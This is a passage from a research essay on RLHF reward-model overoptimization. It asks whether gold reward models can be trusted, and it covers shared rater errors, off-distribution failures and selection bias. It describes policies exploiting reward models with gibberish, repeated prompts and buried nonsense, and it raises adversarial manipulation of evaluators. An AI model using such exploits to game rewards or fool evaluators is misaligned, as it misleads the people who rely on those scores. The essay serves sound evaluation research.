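Comparisons with human choices also showed that the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model had learned to favour length more than its labellers did. Some labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people then chose between the original and the edited version. These people preferred the edit 84.1% of the time, and the reward model did so 82.8% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, people still preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. A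 gold model trained on the same comparisons could easily learn the same bias, as Eisenstein's T5-XXL model may have done.

The gold-model experiments of Gao, Coste and Eisenstein did not include this check, so we can't tell from them how much the gold model's curve differs from the one human raters would have produced. Liu and colleagues did read the optimized outputs in their own gold-model experiment, and found a failure that the gold model had been rewarding.

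Human raters could evaluate just two checkpoints instead of the whole curve, one at the gold score's peak and the other somewhat earlier. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, about 385 independent comparisons at each checkpoint would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in human preference from 60% to 50%. If people preferred the earlier policy, the gold model would have missed some of the overoptimization.

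### Errors that the raters share

Human ratings can reveal only errors that the raters don't make themselves. A proxy trained on the raters' choices will tend to learn their errors too, and these don't show up in the gap between proxy score and human rating, just as an error shared by a proxy and a gold model doesn't show up in the gap between their scores. If the gold model was also trained on those raters' choices, the raters and both models can all overrate the same response.

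In OpenAI's 2019 summarization project, the policy learned to copy from the source. A later paper described its summaries as "high-quality according to the labelers, but fairly low-quality according to the researchers", so the same labellers would have judged the policy a success in a human evaluation.

For the 2020 project, the researchers gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labellers agreed with them. This should reduce the errors that the researchers would recognise, but it can't remove errors that the researchers make too. The researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons, so their judgement was an imprecise standard.

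Length still complicated the ratings even with better-trained labellers. The policies had learned to write longer summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback did better than the one trained only on examples, and differences in length explained about a third of its advantage. Longer summaries can cover more of a post, so preferring them isn't necessarily a mistake. But it's easier for a policy to make a summary longer than to make it more accurate, and ratings alone don't distinguish the effect of length from that of accuracy.

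The paper notes that a reader can catch an inaccurate news summary by reading the article, and predicts that the mistakes of more capable systems will be harder to spot. A rater who can't check a confident false claim may prefer the response that contains it. Both reward models may then learn to favour such claims, and the same rater will favour them again when evaluating the finished policy.

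## When the gold model itself is wrong on optimized outputs

A gold model that learned from its labellers to favour confident false claims makes that error on both ordinary and optimized responses. Other errors appear only after optimization, when the policy writes responses unlike any the gold model learned from. The gold model can make these off-distribution errors because it, like the proxy, is a fine-tuned language model with limited training data, though researchers usually discuss them as a problem for the proxy.

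### Why gold scores become extrapolations

Gao and colleagues used a gold model trained on comparisons collected for the InstructGPT project. Those comparisons show human preferences among the kinds of responses that project's models wrote, and the gold model has to extrapolate to anything else.

The gold model has to extrapolate further after reinforcement learning than after best-of-n sampling. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that best-of-n sampling returns only responses the initial policy wrote, whereas training can make a response common even if it was once too rare to find.

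Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their gold scores mostly to extremal Goodhart, one of four kinds of Goodhart effect that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified in 2018. They apply the idea only to the proxy, because their setup defines the gold score as the truth. Outside that setup, the gold model's scores can also stop tracking human judgement when responses move away from its training data.

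The gold model's size is one reason to expect smaller errors from it. Gold scores declined less with larger proxies in the Gao experiments, but the improvement was roughly logarithmic in parameter count. The proxies span ten doublings, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the 6-billion-parameter gold model is only one doubling beyond the largest. If the same trend applied to the gold model's own errors, it would be only slightly more robust than the best proxy. The analogy is rough because the trend describes how well proxies learn a model's preferences, while the gold model learned people's.

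The gold model's main protection is that nothing trains the policy to raise its score. Its errors grow only as far as they go with a high proxy score. Write p for the proxy score and g for the gold model's error. If the two are jointly normal, each point by which selection raises the proxy score raises the gold model's average error by

Cov(g, p) / Var(p).

In the illustration with 100 candidates, this rate is one quarter.

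Strong reward models have severe errors that seldom show up without a search. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good reference answers when a policy has been trained to find such text, although random text scores low. An ordinary gold-model experiment has some protection from these errors because the policy is trained only against the proxy, so it would reach the gold model's rarest errors mainly when the proxy shares them.

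The formula assumes a fixed pool of candidates, but training can move the policy toward outputs on which the gold model's error no longer averages zero. For example, the gold model might score every response in an unfamiliar format too low.

A more capable policy could also weaken the protection. Gao and colleagues describe adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for stronger ones. A policy that can deliberately manipulate one evaluator might write responses that mislead evaluators in general, including a gold model it never trained against.

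### Experimenters also select on the gold score

Researchers don't train the policy on the gold score, but they use that score to choose when to stop training, how heavily to penalize KL divergence, how to combine proxies and which method to recommend. Each choice optimizes the gold score a little, and so favours whatever the gold model overrates.

Systems tuned on a fixed test set show how large this effect can be. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* reports a pre-registered study in which Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any rewrite that scored better on a small set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that reporting the winning version's score from tuning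 can change whether a tuned system appears to beat its default version.

Both studies recommend measuring the chosen system on questions that weren't used to choose it. This works because the questions have known answers, so the only error comes from which questions were sampled. Fresh prompts would also remove that error from a gold-model experiment, but the gold model would make the same systematic mistakes on them.

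Suppose a researcher trains 16 policies with different settings and picks the one with the highest gold score. The policies' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the gold model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated to quality. The gold scores then have a standard deviation of 1.12. The largest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen policy's gold score is on average 1.98 above the mean, while its true quality is only 1.58 above. Scoring every policy on a million prompts would leave this overstatement of 0.40 unchanged. Removing it would require an evaluator with different errors.

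The winner in this example is still a good choice, and the main harm is that the gold score exaggerates its quality. Selection does more damage when the gold model's errors favour one kind of method. For example, methods that keep the policy close to its starting point also produce responses that are more familiar to the gold model. If the gold model scores unfamiliar responses too low, these methods will look better than they are.

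A gold model can also be biased when it compares policies built on different base models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor responses from language models in their own base family, regardless of which preference data they were trained on. A gold model built on Llama might therefore give a Llama policy a small undeserved advantage over a Qwen policy.

Selection can also exploit an evaluator without any training. In a production system described by Wahi, a revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. An experimenter who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest gold score runs the same risk.

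### What a rising or falling gold curve can mean

Let Q(d) be the policy's average true quality at distance d from the initial policy, and let γ(d) be the gold model's average error on the policy's responses at that distance. The gold curve is Q(d) + γ(d), so its slope is the sum of their slopes. A constant error moves the curve up or down but leaves its peak in the right place. An error that changes with d can hide a fall in true quality or make quality appear to fall when it doesn't.

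| | Gold score | True quality | What people would find when comparing early and late responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden decline | rises | falls | The late responses are worse, although the gold model prefers them |
| Apparent decline | falls | holds or rises | The late responses are as good or better, although the gold model marks them down |
| Real decline | falls | falls | The late responses are worse, as the gold model's scores indicate |

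If quality falls by 0.3 between two checkpoints while the gold model's error (its score minus true quality) rises by 0.5, the gold score rises by 0.2 and a developer would keep training despite the decline. If quality rises by 0.1 while the error falls by 0.4, the gold score falls by 0.3 and the developer would stop too early. Even when quality has declined, the developer may stop too late, because the gold score can peak after quality does.

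The gold model misses a real decline in quality only if it shares an error with the proxy, or if its own error happens to grow as the policy moves. It can show a decline that hasn't happened just by scoring unfamiliar text too low, and language models used as judges tend to do this. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), the summaries that got top marks from GPT-4 had lower average perplexity than those that got top marks from experts. GPT-4 also gave lower marks to summaries of articles that were harder to predict, while the experts' marks showed no such relation.

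*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that almost all the open models tested preferred responses with lower perplexity. Every model's verdicts, including those of the Llama 3.1 models, varied more with perplexity than people's did. These are prompted judges, and fine-tuned reward models could behave differently. But Christian and colleagues found that reward models overvalue frequent words, which suggests a similar bias.

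However, optimized responses aren't always unfamiliar. KL divergence grows when the policy writes text that was improbable under the initial policy, but also when it keeps choosing from a narrower set of responses. A policy that turns every answer into a neat list may have a large KL divergence from the initial policy while writing text that any language model can easily predict. The familiarity bias would then inflate the gold score.

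The shape of a gold curve is not enough to determine which case applies. Wahi cites theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward under best-of-n sampling can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A smooth curve isn't evidence that the gold model is accurate either, because a model can make the same errors consistently. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, which relies on a gold model, notes that model-based evaluations tend to be more consistent than human preferences.

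The most direct evidence of whether the gold model is wrong on optimized responses is how often it agrees with people about them. Eisenstein and colleagues measured T5-XXL's accuracy on summaries from the preference data, so that accuracy may not hold for the policy's much longer summaries. Researchers could get this evidence by having people compare responses from two checkpoints, if they also checked which way the gold model errs when it disagrees with people. Wrongly favouring late responses hides a decline in quality, while wrongly favouring early ones exaggerates a decline or shows one that didn't happen.

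A cheaper way to test an apparent decline is to have a separate model rewrite the late responses in an ordinary style without changing their content. If the gold score recovers but people like the rewritten versions no better than the originals, the gold model was penalizing the style. The rewriter may also correct mistakes or drop irrelevant material, so someone would have to check that the content is the same.

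*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on medical rubrics and scored them on HealthBench-Hard, a set of health questions from outside the training data. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points, which puts the final gold score at about 28%, roughly three points below its peak. Familiarity bias could easily produce a change of that size, and so could a real decline that the gold model partly missed. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points, which a mild bias is less likely to explain.

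In OpenAI's summarization study, people judged the heavily optimized summaries worse, so real declines do happen. A falling gold score therefore probably reflects a real decline in most experiments. It is harder to tell how much quality had already fallen while the gold score was still rising.

### Large reward models that overrated bad responses

The argument so far assumes that a large, accurate reward model can still go badly wrong off-distribution. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested this on three of the strongest open reward models of the time. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward came from NVIDIA, where most of the researchers worked, and the third was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The researchers trained a policy to look for low-quality responses that each model scored highly.

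A finding counted as confirmed if the reward model scored the response above another response to the same prompt but the evaluator preferred the other one. Four people who didn't know which method had produced each response judged about 50 pairs per method. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B each judged responses to 128 prompts, and each confirmed a finding only if it preferred the other response in both presentation orders. For comparison, the researchers also ran ordinary training for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The table gives the share of pairs that each evaluator confirmed.

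| Reward model | Source of the responses | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | Search for overrated responses | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Skywork, 27B | Prolonged ordinary training | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | Search for overrated responses | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | Prolonged ordinary training | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | Search for overrated responses | 79% | 76% | 82% |
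| Nemotron-4, 340B | Prolonged ordinary training | 18% | 23% | 19% |

Each model overrated a different kind of response. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to responses without punctuation. A person would notice any of these flaws at once. The largest model made these errors about as often as the 70-billion-parameter one, so size alone did not prevent them.

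The paper treats the 70-billion-parameter model as the truth in one experiment and shows it to be seriously wrong in another. In the synthetic experiment, it was the gold model. It labelled the training data for proxies built on Llama-3.1-8B, and its scores decided whether a response was bad. In the experiment with real reward models, it was one of the models that the search fooled, and people confirmed the error in 83% of cases.

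This doesn't make the synthetic results wrong. The policy that fooled the 70-billion-parameter model searched against that model directly, while the synthetic experiment searched against a proxy. In that experiment, the 70-billion-parameter model worked well as the gold model. For all 128 test prompts, the search found a response that the proxy scored above average and the gold model scored at least nearly two standard deviations below average. The proxies and the gold model were all built on Llama 3.1, so a gold model can expose severe errors in a proxy from its own family.

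The rows for ordinary training are closer to a normal overoptimization experiment, and the errors there were milder. Bukharin and colleagues report that the overoptimized policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. People confirmed between 18% and 24% of the pairs as errors. For the 70-billion-parameter model, however, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed only 7% and Llama 405B only 3%. Using Llama 405B as the final evaluator would have put the error rate at about an eighth of the human figure.

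This is one of three cases, and it rests on about 50 human judgements, with a standard error of about six points. The judges' figures are also low partly because a verdict that changed between the two orders counted against confirmation. But the same rule applied to the other two reward models, where the judges confirmed about as many cases as people did, or more.

Llama 405B also missed most of the errors the search found in the 70-billion-parameter model, confirming 24% where people confirmed 83%. DeepSeek-R1, from another company, confirmed 71%. Llama 405B wasn't reluctant to confirm errors in general, since it confirmed 99% and 82% of those found in the other two models. The 70-billion-parameter model is built on Llama 3.1 and so belongs to the same family as this judge, which would explain the pattern if both overlook nonsense buried in a long text. Bukharin and colleagues warn that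 judges "may also be fooled" by such responses and so underestimate how often the search succeeds. One low figure doesn't prove a family effect, though, since another Llama-based judge might have done better.

### Whether one model's exploits fool another

A gold model can't detect responses that fooled the proxy if it also gives them high scores. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether responses found for one reward model also fooled the others. They report "some weak transfer" for the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This is evidence against the idea that models from one family always share their errors, but it needs careful interpretation.

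NVIDIA developed both Nemotron models, but built one on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on its own Nemotron-4. The lack of transfer between them shows that two reward models from one company can have quite different severe errors. It doesn't show whether the same is true of models with common pretraining.

The search also limited what transfer the researchers could find. To identify bad responses without asking people, they looked for responses that the target scored highly and a second reward model scored low. The 70-billion-parameter model was the second model for both the Skywork model and the 340-billion-parameter model, so the responses found for those two could not transfer to it by design. Within the Nemotron pair, the search could therefore test transfer only from the 70-billion-parameter model to the 340-billion-parameter one. The researchers acknowledge that they may miss responses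 that every reward model overrates.

Even with this limit, the synthetic experiment usefully compares two proxies that differed only in random seed. On ordinary responses, the disagreement between them had almost no relation to the gold score (a correlation of −0.05). On the responses found by the search, the correlation was −0.70, so responses that divided the proxies tended to get low gold scores. Two models with the same pretraining and labels can therefore disagree sharply about extreme responses. Part of the −0.70 correlation arises because the search was designed to find disagreement.

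Other work shows that reward models share milder tendencies. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical data keep different value biases inherited from their base models, and the lean reported in *RewardBench 2* also varies with the base model family. These results are compatible with weak transfer. An average tendency, such as higher scores for certain words, can come from pretraining and appear in every model built on the same base, while a severe error on a strange response may depend on details of a single model's weights. In the earlier study of ten reward models, even models from the same developer ranked words very differently.

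If this explanation is right, a gold model will usually catch bizarre exploits, such as gibberish that the proxy scores highly, and miss plausible ones, such as responses that are somewhat too long, too neatly formatted or too confident. Both models are more likely to reward the plausible exploits because the preference behind them probably comes from shared pretraining or shared labels. A policy also reaches plausible exploits more easily. Lyu and colleagues found that, with judges of maths answers, a policy first exploits the errors it already triggers fairly often.

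Bukharin and colleagues also retrained their reward models with about 1,000 of the overrated responses added to the training data as rejected examples. Policies then improved for two to three times as many steps before declining as they did with ordinary reward models, but their peak quality rose only slightly. Developers could retrain a gold model in the same way, but this would fix only errors that some other reward model doesn't share.
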